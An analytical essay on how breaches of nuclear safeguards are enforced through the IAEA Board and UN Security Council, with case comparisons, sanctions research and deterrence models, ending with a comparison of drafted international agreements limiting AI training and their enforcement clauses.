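Timing may explain as much as the US alliance does about why South Korea avoided a finding of non-compliance and Romania did not. In 1992 such a finding carried little stigma, and Romania's new rulers had no reason to resist one against Ceaușescu's regime. By late 2004 governments were arguing over whether to apply the term to Iran, and it had come to suggest sanctions or worse.

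The two explanations fit all eight countries only when combined. The Council has penalised a state over its nuclear programme only when the breach was serious, the state was resisting and no permanent member was prepared to block the penalty. All three conditions held for Iraq in 1991, Iran in 2006 and North Korea after its first test. Russia protected Syria, and China protected North Korea until 2006. Libya had stopped resisting, and the breaches by Romania, South Korea and Egypt were minor.

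This rule describes past cases better than it predicts new ones. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a permanent member will block a penalty until it does, and China protected North Korea for thirteen years before voting for sanctions. "Alliance" is also too narrow a word for the politics over Syria, since the British adviser who urged Amano to be cautious was apparently thinking of the Iranian case, not of any friendship with Assad.

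### The charge of double standards

Iran has exploited these differences. Goldschmidt, a critic of Iran's position, agrees that the Board's responses to Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt were "inconsistent". He proposes that the Board declare South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance even now and report them to the Security Council for information only. Findlay doubts that any government wants to reopen the cases, and thinks doing so would be close to trying the countries twice for the same breaches.

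South Korea had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in a laboratory, while Iran had hidden 1,800 kg of imported uranium compounds and was building plants for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Those quantities make it hard to accept the view, which Inter Press Service attributed to American officials, that South Korea's violations were "if anything, worse than those of Iran". Critics have a stronger complaint about procedure. Both states had concealed enrichment and plutonium work. If the Board could find Iran in non-compliance, it could have found South Korea in non-compliance too and reported it for information only, as it had done with Libya eight months earlier.

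Iran also objects to how the Agency handled Syria. In the Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), its delegation criticized the Agency's work between 2008 and 2011, saying that conclusions should not rest solely on satellite images, other governments' information and unproven inferences. But the Agency had also used samples from the site, and it had just confirmed its conclusion. Iran's criticism of Israel was stronger, because Israel destroyed a site that inspectors should have examined, refused to share its evidence and suffered no penalty.

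A broader version of the charge concerns the states outside the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and the Board has never found any of them in non-compliance. They never accepted comprehensive safeguards, so they have no such agreement to break, and the Board could not treat them as it treated Iran.

The Council could have done more about Israel, India and Pakistan, because it can act on any threat to peace. It called on Israel in 1981 to put its nuclear plants under safeguards and condemned the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests in 1998, but it imposed no sanctions on any of the three. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying states without comprehensive safeguards. A government that joins the treaty and cheats therefore risks penalties that a government outside it does not. The legal reply explains this difference but doesn't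 make it fair, and Iran and its supporters can keep citing the difference in Vienna and New York.

### The intervals in eight countries

The table gives the main dates for all eight countries. The time since the previous step is in brackets, and Iran appears twice because the Board made two separate findings.

| Country | Breach disclosed | Finding by the Board | Board's decision to report | First Council penalty |
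|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 7 July 1991 | 18 July 1991 (11 days) | 18 July 1991 (same day) | 6 August 1990, over Kuwait (11 months before the report) |
| Romania | Late April 1992 | 17 June 1992 (about 7 weeks) | 17 June 1992 (same day) | None |
| North Korea | 22 February 1993 | 1 April 1993 (5 weeks) | 1 April 1993 (same day) | 14 October 2006 (13 years 6 months) |
| Iran, first case | 14 August 2002 | 24 September 2005 (3 years 1 month) | 4 February 2006 (4 months) | 23 December 2006 (10½ months) |
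| Libya | 19 December 2003 | March 2004 (about 3 months) | March 2004 (same day) | None |
| South Korea | August 2004 | None | None | None |
| Egypt | September 2004 | None | None | None |
| Syria | April 2008 | 9 June 2011 (3 years 1 month) | 9 June 2011 (same day) | None |
| Iran, second case | 2019 | 12 June 2025 (about 6 years) | 9 September 2026 (15 months) | 27 September 2025, through snapback (11 months before the report) |

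The disclosure dates are the least certain, because breaches tend to come out in stages. North Korea's disclosure date is the day Blix showed the Board the evidence, although inspectors had noticed the discrepancy in 1992.

A quick decision by the Board has not meant quick action by the Council. The Board took five weeks to reach a finding on North Korea, but the Council then took more than thirteen years to impose a penalty. The Board took as long to reach a finding on Syria as it did in the first Iranian case, yet Iran was under UN sanctions fifteen months after the finding and Syria never was. Of the six states the Board has reported, the Council penalised only North Korea and Iran after a report, and only Iran within a year of it.

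Eight countries are enough to disprove some general claims. Romania, Libya and Syria show that a report does not always lead to a penalty. Syria avoided one even though its breach was grave and it refused to cooperate for years. Iraq shows that a penalty can come before a report.

Eight countries are too few to measure how much the seriousness of the breach, the state's cooperation, and a permanent member's willingness to block a penalty each matter. Even if each factor is treated as a simple yes or no, there are eight possible combinations, and these countries cover only five. For instance, no state with a minor breach has kept resisting, so we cannot tell from these cases whether obstruction alone would bring sanctions.

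The cases also influenced each other. Governments treated Libya leniently partly to encourage Iran, and Goldschmidt believes the decision on South Korea affected the one on Egypt. These cases are also only a selection of the breaches, because Agency staff settled most others before they reached the Board.

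## What statistical studies and formal models say about enforcement

Political scientists have also studied larger samples than these eight countries. Some have compared UN sanctions over nuclear programmes with UN sanctions over wars, coups and terrorism. Others have compared the states that sought nuclear weapons with the many that never did. Enforcement looks weak in the first type of study and fairly strong in the second, mostly because the two include different cases.

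### How often UN sanctions succeed

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, produced the most detailed study of UN sanctions. Targeted sanctions fall on particular people, companies or goods rather than a whole economy. According to *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker and Hudáková, 2015), the consortium divided the 23 targeted sanctions regimes since 1991 into 63 episodes, starting a new episode when the sanctions or their main purpose changed. It then assessed whether each episode's sanctions had coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained it by raising its costs, or sent a signal that stigmatised it for breaking a norm.

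An episode counted as effective only if its outcome scored at least four out of five and the UN sanctions had at least reinforced the other measures that produced that outcome. For coercion, such a score meant that the target had met most of the Council's objectives.

| Rating | Attempts to coerce | Attempts to constrain | Attempts to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
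| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

The figure for coercion is based on only five successes. Across all three purposes, the consortium counted 38 successes in 175 attempts, or 22 per cent. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* had reported an average of 31 per cent from a preliminary count of 56 episodes, so the result depends somewhat on which episodes the researchers include and how they score them.

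Seven episodes concerned nuclear proliferation, four in Iran and three in North Korea. The consortium rated none of them effective for any purpose. It rated all seven "mixed" as signals, but only the first North Korean episode "mixed" for coercion. During that episode, from 2006 to 2009, North Korea temporarily shut down Yongbyon.

This poor record leaves out some of the strongest evidence for sanctions. The sample excludes the embargo on Iraq before 2003 because it was comprehensive, but that embargo probably did more than any other UN measure to keep a nuclear programme from restarting. The ratings also predate the 2015 deal with Iran and the heavy sanctions imposed on North Korea in 2016 and 2017.

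In 2016, Biersteker told Canadian members of parliament that the consortium now counted five Iranian episodes and judged the last one effective (testimony published by openparliament.ca). He gave much of the credit to the six governments' softer bargaining position and to luck, meaning Rouhani's unexpected election. This revision changes the nuclear record from no successes in seven episodes to one in eight.

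The UN's contribution is also hard to isolate. Regional organisations had their own sanctions in force in 77 per cent of the consortium's episodes, and individual governments in 63 per cent. American and European measures did most of the economic damage to Iran. A researcher who credits the Council with making those measures acceptable will score the episode higher than one who credits it only with its own bans.

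### Why the visible cases mislead

A larger problem, which statisticians call selection bias, affects every study of sanctions that governments have imposed. If a threat of sanctions works, the state gives way or never starts the prohibited activity, and governments impose no sanctions. These studies therefore include only cases in which the threat had already failed.

The success rate of imposed sanctions does not measure how well the threat of sanctions deters governments. Suppose that 40 governments consider building a bomb, and the threat persuades 36 of them to drop the idea. The other four expect to withstand sanctions, so they go ahead, and none of them stops when the Council penalises them. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will report a success rate of zero, although the threat worked in 90 per cent of cases. The reported rate would also be zero if the 36 governments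 had never wanted a bomb and the threat had achieved nothing. Case histories of Iran and North Korea cannot show which of these is closer to the truth.

One statistical way to correct for selection is to model together which disputes lead to sanctions and which sanctions succeed. The political scientist Irfan Nooruddin did this for economic sanctions in general and found that the correction changed the results significantly. He also argued that earlier studies were wrong to leave out the target's type of government.

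Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, conclude that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. They describe imposition as a failure on both sides, because the target has underestimated the sender's resolve and the sender has failed to convince it. In a database of almost 200 cases, sanctions succeeded about a third of the time, but nearly half the time when trade with the sender was worth more than a tenth of the target's economy. About 40 per cent of the successes came in the first year, before the target had time to adjust. North Korea traded little with the countries most eager to punish it and had more than thirteen years to prepare.

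### Programmes that never started

Nicholas Miller applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He found that since the late 1970s, when the US Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible by writing it into law, the threat had deterred states from starting new programmes, but the sanctions themselves had failed to stop programmes already under way. He drew on a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

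The deterred states were those that depended most on the United States for trade, aid or protection. Sanctions had little effect on the states that went ahead, because they were isolated and inward-looking. According to Brown University's profile of the researcher Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen states began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun one since.

South Korea and Taiwan both started programmes and then gave them up under American pressure, which makes them apparent exceptions to the finding. Miller explains in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. Iran and North Korea, by contrast, had much less to lose from the start.

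The decline in new programmes has other possible causes. The NPT came into force in 1970, and exporters of nuclear technology tightened their controls later in the decade. A state that depends on the United States may also have an American promise of defence, and so less need for a bomb. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases support Miller's argument, because both governments faced serious military threats and still stopped their programmes. These cases make it likely that American pressure had an effect, but not that it caused most of the decline.

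Miller's evidence offers limited support for reporting breaches to the Security Council. The threats he studied came from the United States, which could carry them out without an IAEA finding or a Security Council vote. The IAEA may still have contributed by making secret nuclear work more likely to be discovered. But if Miller is right, the penalty that deterred most governments was the loss of American support. That deterrent also depends on American politics, and a reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's discussion of Miller's later book on the subject doubts that the Congressional activism behind it can survive party polarisation.

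### Whether the NPT changes behaviour

Selection also makes it harder to tell whether the NPT itself restrains its members. Few members have sought nuclear weapons, but the governments most willing to join were those with no interest in them, so the treaty might only reflect intentions they already had.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used the other treaties each state had joined to estimate its general willingness to accept treaty commitments. After accounting for this willingness, they found that NPT members were less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

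CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes two ways supporters think the treaty works. Inspections and reporting reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and membership affects domestic politics. Only the first depends on enforcement, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's result does not show how much of the treaty's effect comes from it. A government might keep its promise out of habit, or because its scientists and officials have built careers on peaceful work.

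Other researchers doubt that statistics can settle the matter. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a table of 13 quantitative studies with differing results and examines whether the treaty's effect can be identified at all. One problem is that a government's general willingness to join treaties is an imperfect guide to whether it wants a bomb. Another is that almost every state is now a member, so there are hardly any non-members for comparison. Kaplow (2015) tries to get around this lack of variation in membership by looking at which of the regime's many agreements and bodies a state has joined, not just whether it belongs to the NPT.

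Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from its members' intentions, so their study remains better evidence than a simple count of how few members have cheated. It supports the claim that the treaty restrains some governments, but is much weaker support for any particular estimate of the size of that effect.

### Great powers as a cartel

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) presents a formal model in which the NPT needs both of two arrangements that commentators usually treat as alternatives. One is a grand bargain, in which states give up the bomb voluntarily in return for benefits. The other is a cartel, in which the nuclear powers force other states to go without it. In the model, some states comply only under coercion, and the superpowers can coerce them only by working together. Coercion takes so many resources that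 the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly.

Coe and Vaynman also use the model to explain why rivals would cooperate. Early in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union saw their own allies seek nuclear weapons and become harder to control. Each had reason to restrain its own allies if the other did the same. Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation through the negotiation of the NPT and test the model against data on how the superpowers responded when states failed to join or comply. They conclude, unlike most of the earlier studies they discuss, that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

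The Council's record broadly fits the model. It imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea when Russia and China agreed with the United States that a new nuclear state would harm them all, and enforcement broke down when they no longer acted on that view. Rivalry alone cannot explain the breakdown, because the superpowers cooperated on non-proliferation during much of the Cold War. Russia also had a more specific reason to protect North Korea, because North Korea was supplying it with arms.

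### The basic deterrence condition

A much simpler model shows how the weak points of the reporting route combine. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain from cheating, *P* the harm a penalty would do to it, and *p* the chance that the penalty is imposed. The expected harm from the penalty is then *p* × *P*. If the government keeps its gain even when penalised, the penalty deters cheating only if *p* × *P* is greater than *G*, so *P* must be greater than *G* divided by *p*.

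On the reporting route, *p* is the product of three chances: that inspectors detect the breach, that the Board then makes a finding and reports it, and that the Council then acts. If these are, for illustration, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, *p* is 0.216, and the penalty must exceed about 4.6 times the gain to deter a breach. If the Council were certain to act, *p* would rise to 0.72, and a penalty of about 1.4 times the gain would be enough.

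| Change to the starting values | Overall chance of a penalty | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.216 | 4.6 |
| Detection is certain | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Finding and report are certain | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Council action is certain | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| Detection falls to 0.1 | 0.027 | 37 |
| Detection falls to 0.1, but Council action is certain | 0.09 | 11 |

With these values, reforming the Council would help far more than improving inspections or making the Board stricter, because the Council is the weakest step. But the last two rows show that even a Council that always acted would deter few governments if inspectors seldom found anything.

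The starting values are guesses, but the historical record gives a rough check on two of them. The Board has reported six states to the Council, which then penalised two of them, close to the starting value of 0.3. That value may be too low, because Romania and Libya had already put matters right, so the Council had no reason to penalise them. The starting value of 0.9 for a Board finding is slightly high, since the Board made findings against six of the eight states brought before it.

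It also assumes that governments will share what they know. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, examines why a government that strongly supports the rules may hide another state's violation, and tests the theory on American decisions. The United States withheld its evidence on Syria for seven months after the Israeli strike.

Nobody can measure how likely detection is, because undetected breaches leave no record. Iran worked on centrifuges for 18 years before inspectors learned of it, so a 0.8 chance of detection is probably too high for a state without an Additional Protocol.

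The thresholds also depend on the assumption that a penalised state keeps its gain. If the penalty also took away the whole gain, the thresholds would fall to about 3.6 times the gain at the starting values and 0.4 times if Council action were certain. This is one reason to act early, while a programme can still be dismantled. Delay also weakens the penalty. For a government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a penalty that comes three years after the gain counts for a quarter less, and the threshold at the starting values rises from 4.6 to 6.2 times the gain. With a delay of thirteen and a half years, as in North Korea, it rises to about 17 times.

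An average chance of enforcement can also hide large differences between states. If half of all offenders each faced a 0.6 chance of Council action, and the other half faced none because a permanent member protected them, the average would still be 0.3. A penalty of 2.3 times the gain would deter the first group, but no UN penalty, however large, would deter the protected states.

The condition leaves out national sanctions, military attack and the rewards for staying within the rules. Miller's findings suggest that these matter more to many governments than anything the Council might do. The calculation is therefore an estimate of what reporting breaches to the Council could achieve alone.

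### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt's proposals address the weakest number in the calculation. In January 2006 he called on the Council to adopt a generic resolution, naming no country, that would automatically authorise three steps whenever the Agency found a state in non-compliance. His 2008 study included a draft of the resolution and a model "Temporary Complementary Protocol", which would give inspectors the extra powers he thinks they need in a state that has broken the rules. The cases of Iran and North Korea had convinced him that even the Additional Protocol was too weak for such states.

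The main advantage would come from adopting the resolution before any new case arose. Council members would then be voting on a general rule without knowing whose ally it would affect first. A later offender could not count on a veto, because the Council would already have voted. The wider inspection powers would also raise the chance of finding anything the state had still not declared.

By March 2010 Goldschmidt was proposing a resolution specifically on Iran that would automatically impose "strong and well-defined sanctions" if the country produced highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. He acknowledged that such a preventive resolution had no precedent. Because the triggers were specific acts, they would have covered work that safeguards allow. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or above, so if such a resolution had still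 been in force in 2021, Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent that year would have triggered the sanctions without any finding by the Board.

### Objections to automatic penalties

Someone still has to decide whether the condition for a penalty has been met. *Inspections and Their Enforcement* points out that the Council promised further measures over Kosovo and Iraq without specifying who would judge whether a material breach had occurred. Goldschmidt's generic resolution would leave that judgement to the Agency, where no state has a veto. But the governments on the Board would then know that a vote for a finding was also a vote for the measures that followed. They avoided findings for similar reasons over Iran in 2003 and South Korea in 2004.

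The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the Council is certain to act and the chance of detection is 0.8, the automatic rule deters better than the present system as long as the chance of a finding stays above 0.27. That chance could fall from 0.9 by more than two-thirds before the reform weakened deterrence. The Board's past caution makes some fall likely, but probably not one that large for serious breaches. For minor breaches, the Board might stop making findings altogether unless the resolution exempted states that had reported the problem themselves and corrected it.

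Public accusation can also make a state less willing to comply. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Pauly, 2021) argues that governments caught with a secret programme give way more readily if they can deny that they ever had one. Denial is easier with nuclear technology because most of it has peaceful uses. A leader who can present a retreat as a technical adjustment avoids the political damage of backing down at home. South Korea's government, which attributed the experiments to scientists acting without its knowledge, fits this account. Libya openly renounced its programme, so denial is not always necessary, but Libya also had assurances that it would not be punished. An automatic penalty after a formal finding would make both denial and such assurances harder.

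Advance notice also has a drawback. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions hurt most when the target does not expect them, since a state that sees them coming can stockpile goods and find other markets. But a penalty can deter a state only if the state knows about it beforehand. A published list of automatic sanctions would therefore discourage some governments and help the most determined ones prepare.

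Penalties also deter only if a government expects to avoid them by complying. Miller (2019) recommends that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and put the nuclear issue ahead of their other disputes with the state under sanctions. The deterrence condition depends on the difference between the chance of a penalty for cheating and the chance of one despite compliance. If a government thinks it has a 0.1 chance of being penalised even if it complies, that difference falls from 0.216 to 0.116, and the penalty must be 8.6 times the gain from cheating instead of 4.6. Iran had reason to expect penalties despite compliance after the United States left the 2015 deal.

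### Penalising withdrawal

An automatic rule suits withdrawal from the NPT better than it suits a safeguards breach. The state announces its withdrawal in writing, so nobody has to detect it and the Board does not have to make a finding. Only the Council's response remains uncertain. If the chance that the Council acts is 0.3, a penalty must be 3.3 times the gain from leaving to deter withdrawal. If action were certain, the penalty would only have to exceed the gain. A contributor to the Atlantic Council, writing during Russia's war in Ukraine, proposed that the UN Secretary-General ask the Council for a generic Chapter VII resolution settling in advance how the Council regards any withdrawal.

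The legal objection is that Article X of the treaty gives every member a right to leave. That right does not rule out sanctions, because the Council can act under Chapter VII against lawful conduct if it considers the conduct a threat to peace. But it is hard to decide in advance that every withdrawal would be such a threat. A state might leave because a neighbour had tested a bomb, which is the kind of extraordinary event the article was written for. A rule limited to states the Board has already found in non-compliance would have covered North Korea in 2003 and would leave the right intact for everyone else.

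If leaving the treaty brings certain punishment and cheating from within does not, a government that wants a bomb has more reason to stay and obstruct inspectors. That may still be better than withdrawal, because a state that stays remains subject to its safeguards agreement.

### Why permanent members resist being bound

The five permanent members would all have to accept any such resolution, and each would give up some of its ability to use the veto for partners it may later need to protect. *Libya as Prologue*, from the London defence institute RUSI, predicts that a permanent member would block sanctions on an ally however compelling the case. The same applies to the United States, which did not want South Korea reported in 2004. Under a standing resolution, a finding against South Korea would have had much more serious consequences for it.

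Russia and China would also lose bargaining power under a standing resolution. They won major concessions in exchange for their votes on the Iran resolutions, and they would no longer have such votes to trade. Both governments have also distrusted automatic clauses since the invasion of Iraq.

Sanctions are harder to lift than to leave in place, because any permanent member can veto their removal. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023), some Council members already complain that others prolong sanctions by setting conditions "too high to ever be met". An automatic rule with no end date would strengthen that complaint. The Council has also become less willing to impose new sanctions. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* counts eleven new UN sanctions regimes in the 1990s and only four in the most recent decade, and notes that elected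 members have become reluctant too.

A binding resolution would not guarantee a painful penalty either. In the deterrence condition, *P* is the harm the state suffers, which depends on whether its main trading partners apply the sanctions. China voted for the early measures against North Korea but enforced them loosely. If a permanent member accepted an automatic rule and then ignored it, the chance of Council action would formally be 1, but the penalty would fall towards zero.

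A narrower rule that covers one country for a limited time is easier to negotiate. Russia and China accepted the snapback clause on those terms in 2015, as part of a deal they wanted. But RUSI's *Snapback* argues that the use of the clause ten years later added to a wider crisis of legitimacy in international institutions. Neither government is likely to agree to another such clause soon.

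## AI agreements that copy the route and those that replace it

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, some with fully worded articles, and the drafts differ most over what should happen after a breach. Some keep the nuclear route, in which a body like the IAEA Board refers breaches to a higher one. Others let governments cut off the offender's supply of chips, or attack its data centres, without waiting for the Security Council.

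Most drafts limit training, the process by which a model learns from data. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so the strictest limit is 10,000 times lower than the loosest. The European Union's AI Act uses the highest figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, to identify models that may pose a "systemic risk".

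### A referral at the top of a ladder

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) copies the nuclear procedure most closely. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, would mostly drive their use out of sight. Gomes says governments should build the checks into chips instead. Chips would log how much training they had done, and inspectors would compare the logs with what operators had declared. A missed report, an odd pattern of use or a credible tip would lead to closer scrutiny, much like a special inspection in the nuclear system.

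The penalties rise in steps. An operator that breaks the rules must first correct the breach under closer monitoring. If the breach continues, the operator loses its certification and can no longer connect to certified infrastructure. Serious or repeated violations go to a "multilateral enforcement body", a step that Gomes models on the Board's power to report a state to the Security Council. Governments might then jointly impose export controls or cut off the offender's access to shared compute.

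Gomes does not identify the enforcement body or set a voting rule or a deadline for any step, and the nuclear cases stalled on these points. The lower steps may matter more than they did in the nuclear cases, because losing certification could hurt a country that depends on certified data centres far more than losing the IAEA's technical assistance hurt Iran or North Korea. But Gomes acknowledges that export controls belong to governments, so the last step would still depend on what each one chose to do.

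Some of the enforcement would happen inside the chips, which would have to confirm at regular intervals that they were following the rules. A chip that missed a check would lose some of its capability. Elsewhere Gomes argues that slowing chips remotely or revoking their licences should need authorisation from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons cannot be armed by one person alone. This would stop a single government or manufacturer from abusing the controls, but it would also let any party whose approval was required block a penalty. Gomes does not explain how the rule fits with automatic restrictions on chips that miss a check.

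Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would leave the judgement to experts. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States, would examine every model above a compute threshold. If they found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to pause the model's development, with no council vote required.

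Under this wording, the institutes should be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but a pause follows only if they determine that it is unacceptable. Britain's institute has stated that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so many models could meet neither condition. According to the review, an institute may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. A branch of the American government would then judge American companies, whereas IAEA inspectors answer to an international body. Each government would also carry out the pause at home, so it could block one by doing nothing.

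### An executive council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the most detailed enforcement clauses. MIRI regards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and require permission for any above 10²². Countries would have 120 days to move AI chips to declared sites, wherever a group of chips has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

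An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only if both agreed. Either could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. If the two governments agreed, they could amend the agreement for every other party. The commentary compares this council to the IAEA Board, but the Board has 35 members and no veto, so the council more closely resembles a Security Council with only two permanent members.

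Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as practical because the two countries lead in AI, no agreement could work without them, and a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. Other powerful states could join later.

The effect of the two vetoes depends on what happens when the council cannot agree. Permitted training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors are both at the site and have both approved the work in writing, so a refusal by either blocks it. Snapback worked similarly against Iran, because governments had to win a vote to keep sanctions lifted. When a breach is alleged, however, disagreement protects the accused. If the head of the Technical Body tightens a limit in an emergency, the change also lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. The draft is therefore much weaker against anything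 the United States or China might hide than against training that countries declare.

Its deadlines are much shorter than any in the nuclear texts. A government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council approves a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and search vehicles as they leave, a precaution that would have helped when Iraq moved its enrichment equipment in 1991. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

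If the United States and China both suspected a third country of hiding a data centre, and the country gave an unconvincing answer on the fifth day, the council could approve an inspection at once and inspectors could enter on the sixth. The Board took more than three years to reach a finding on Syria. The council could also be slow, because it has no deadline for its decisions. If China suspected the United States instead, the United States would still have to answer within five days, but the inspection and the individual inspectors would need its consent.

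The commentary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for these inspections. Under that convention, however, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, whereas MIRI's draft requires a unanimous vote to start one.

If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, whereas the IAEA Board can call only for the return of material and equipment that a state received as assistance. The council can also call for sanctions, though the draft does not expressly oblige parties to impose them.

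The UN has a minor role in the draft. The articles mention an appeal to the Security Council once, at the end of a list of measures that should normally come before the use of force. The commentary adds that the Executive Council could take its recommendations to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but the draft has no equivalent of the "shall report" requirement in the IAEA Statute. An appeal would rarely help if the accused were the United States or China, the two founding members, because both also have vetoes in the Security Council. Going there would also give three more governments the power to block a penalty.

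### Force without a vote

The draft relies instead on what it calls "Protective Actions". Any party with "credible evidence" that a state or company is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may act against it, whether or not the target has joined the agreement. The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Parties should use them as a last resort and try sanctions, visa bans or the Security Council first, except in an emergency.

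A government can act without an inspector first confirming the evidence or a council voting. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, but it can condemn an action only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a judgement against themselves.

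This is the fastest penalty in any of the proposals and the hardest to block. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves against such a threat regardless of a treaty's terms, and that open rules make the threat of force more credible and harder to misuse. The second claim is doubtful because the acting government judges its own evidence. The United States and Britain did so over Iraq in 2003 and were wrong about the nuclear programme.

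The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs. Some lawyers extend it to imminent attacks, but training a model is not an armed attack. Parties could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but not on behalf of countries that never joined. Article 103 also gives the Charter priority over any other treaty.

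The commentary lists the Stuxnet worm, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. It explains that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it works. Two of these badly damaged verification, because inspectors lost most of their access in Iraq and Iran afterwards.

A country that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that time it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, the other parties still treat it as a lawful target of Protective Actions. The commentary acknowledges that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. It suggests stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres, but the draft agreement does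 not include them.

### Fifteen seats and no veto

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book, shares most of its wording with MIRI's agreement and sets the same compute limits and deadlines (24 hours, 36 hours and five days). The two texts differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

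This draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council. Its make-up matches the Security Council's, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for countries elected to two-year terms. But each member has one vote and a majority decides, so no country has a veto. With everyone present, eight votes are enough to order an inspection or find a violation. If inspectors suspected a hidden data centre in Russia, the council could order an inspection by nine votes to six even if all five permanent members voted against it.

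An accused country could still cause some delay, because it must approve the individual inspectors. The council can only "call for" sanctions. Making them binding on every UN member would require a vote in the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto it.

If Anyone Builds It is more lenient than MIRI on declared training. If the agency does not respond to a notice within 30 days, the training may begin, although the agency can extend the period as often as it needs. The agency keeps what it learns about declared training to itself unless it concludes that a country has broken the treaty, and then it gives every party enough information to judge. By contrast, MIRI's Technical Body would pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That would suit two governments that do not trust each other, but smaller countries would have to rely on what the two chose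 to share.

Protective Actions need no prior vote in this draft either, but the council reviews them afterwards by majority vote and reports to a conference of all the parties. A permanent member could therefore be formally condemned for an unjustified strike.

The drafters admit in their annotations that they are "not well-versed in international law". The hardest question is whether the United States, China or Russia would join. All five permanent members accept majority voting on the IAEA Board, but their own safeguards are voluntary. Under this draft, a majority could send inspectors into their most valuable data centres. MIRI's two vetoes seem necessary to get Washington and Beijing to sign at all, but they would protect the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

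### Withheld chips and expiring licences

Governments that control something every AI developer needs may be able to withhold it without a council's permission. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an enforcement system based on this idea. An International AI Agency would set standards and check whether countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make the most advanced AI chips would refuse to export large quantities of them to any state the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by complying.

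The plan needs very few participants. Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips depend on between one and three companies, while between 6 and 59 companies make each type of equipment that the nuclear exporters' group controls. The essential chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Advanced chips also go out of date within years or even months, so a country cannot protect itself for long by stockpiling them. Refusing to export requires no Security Council vote, so Russia could not veto it.

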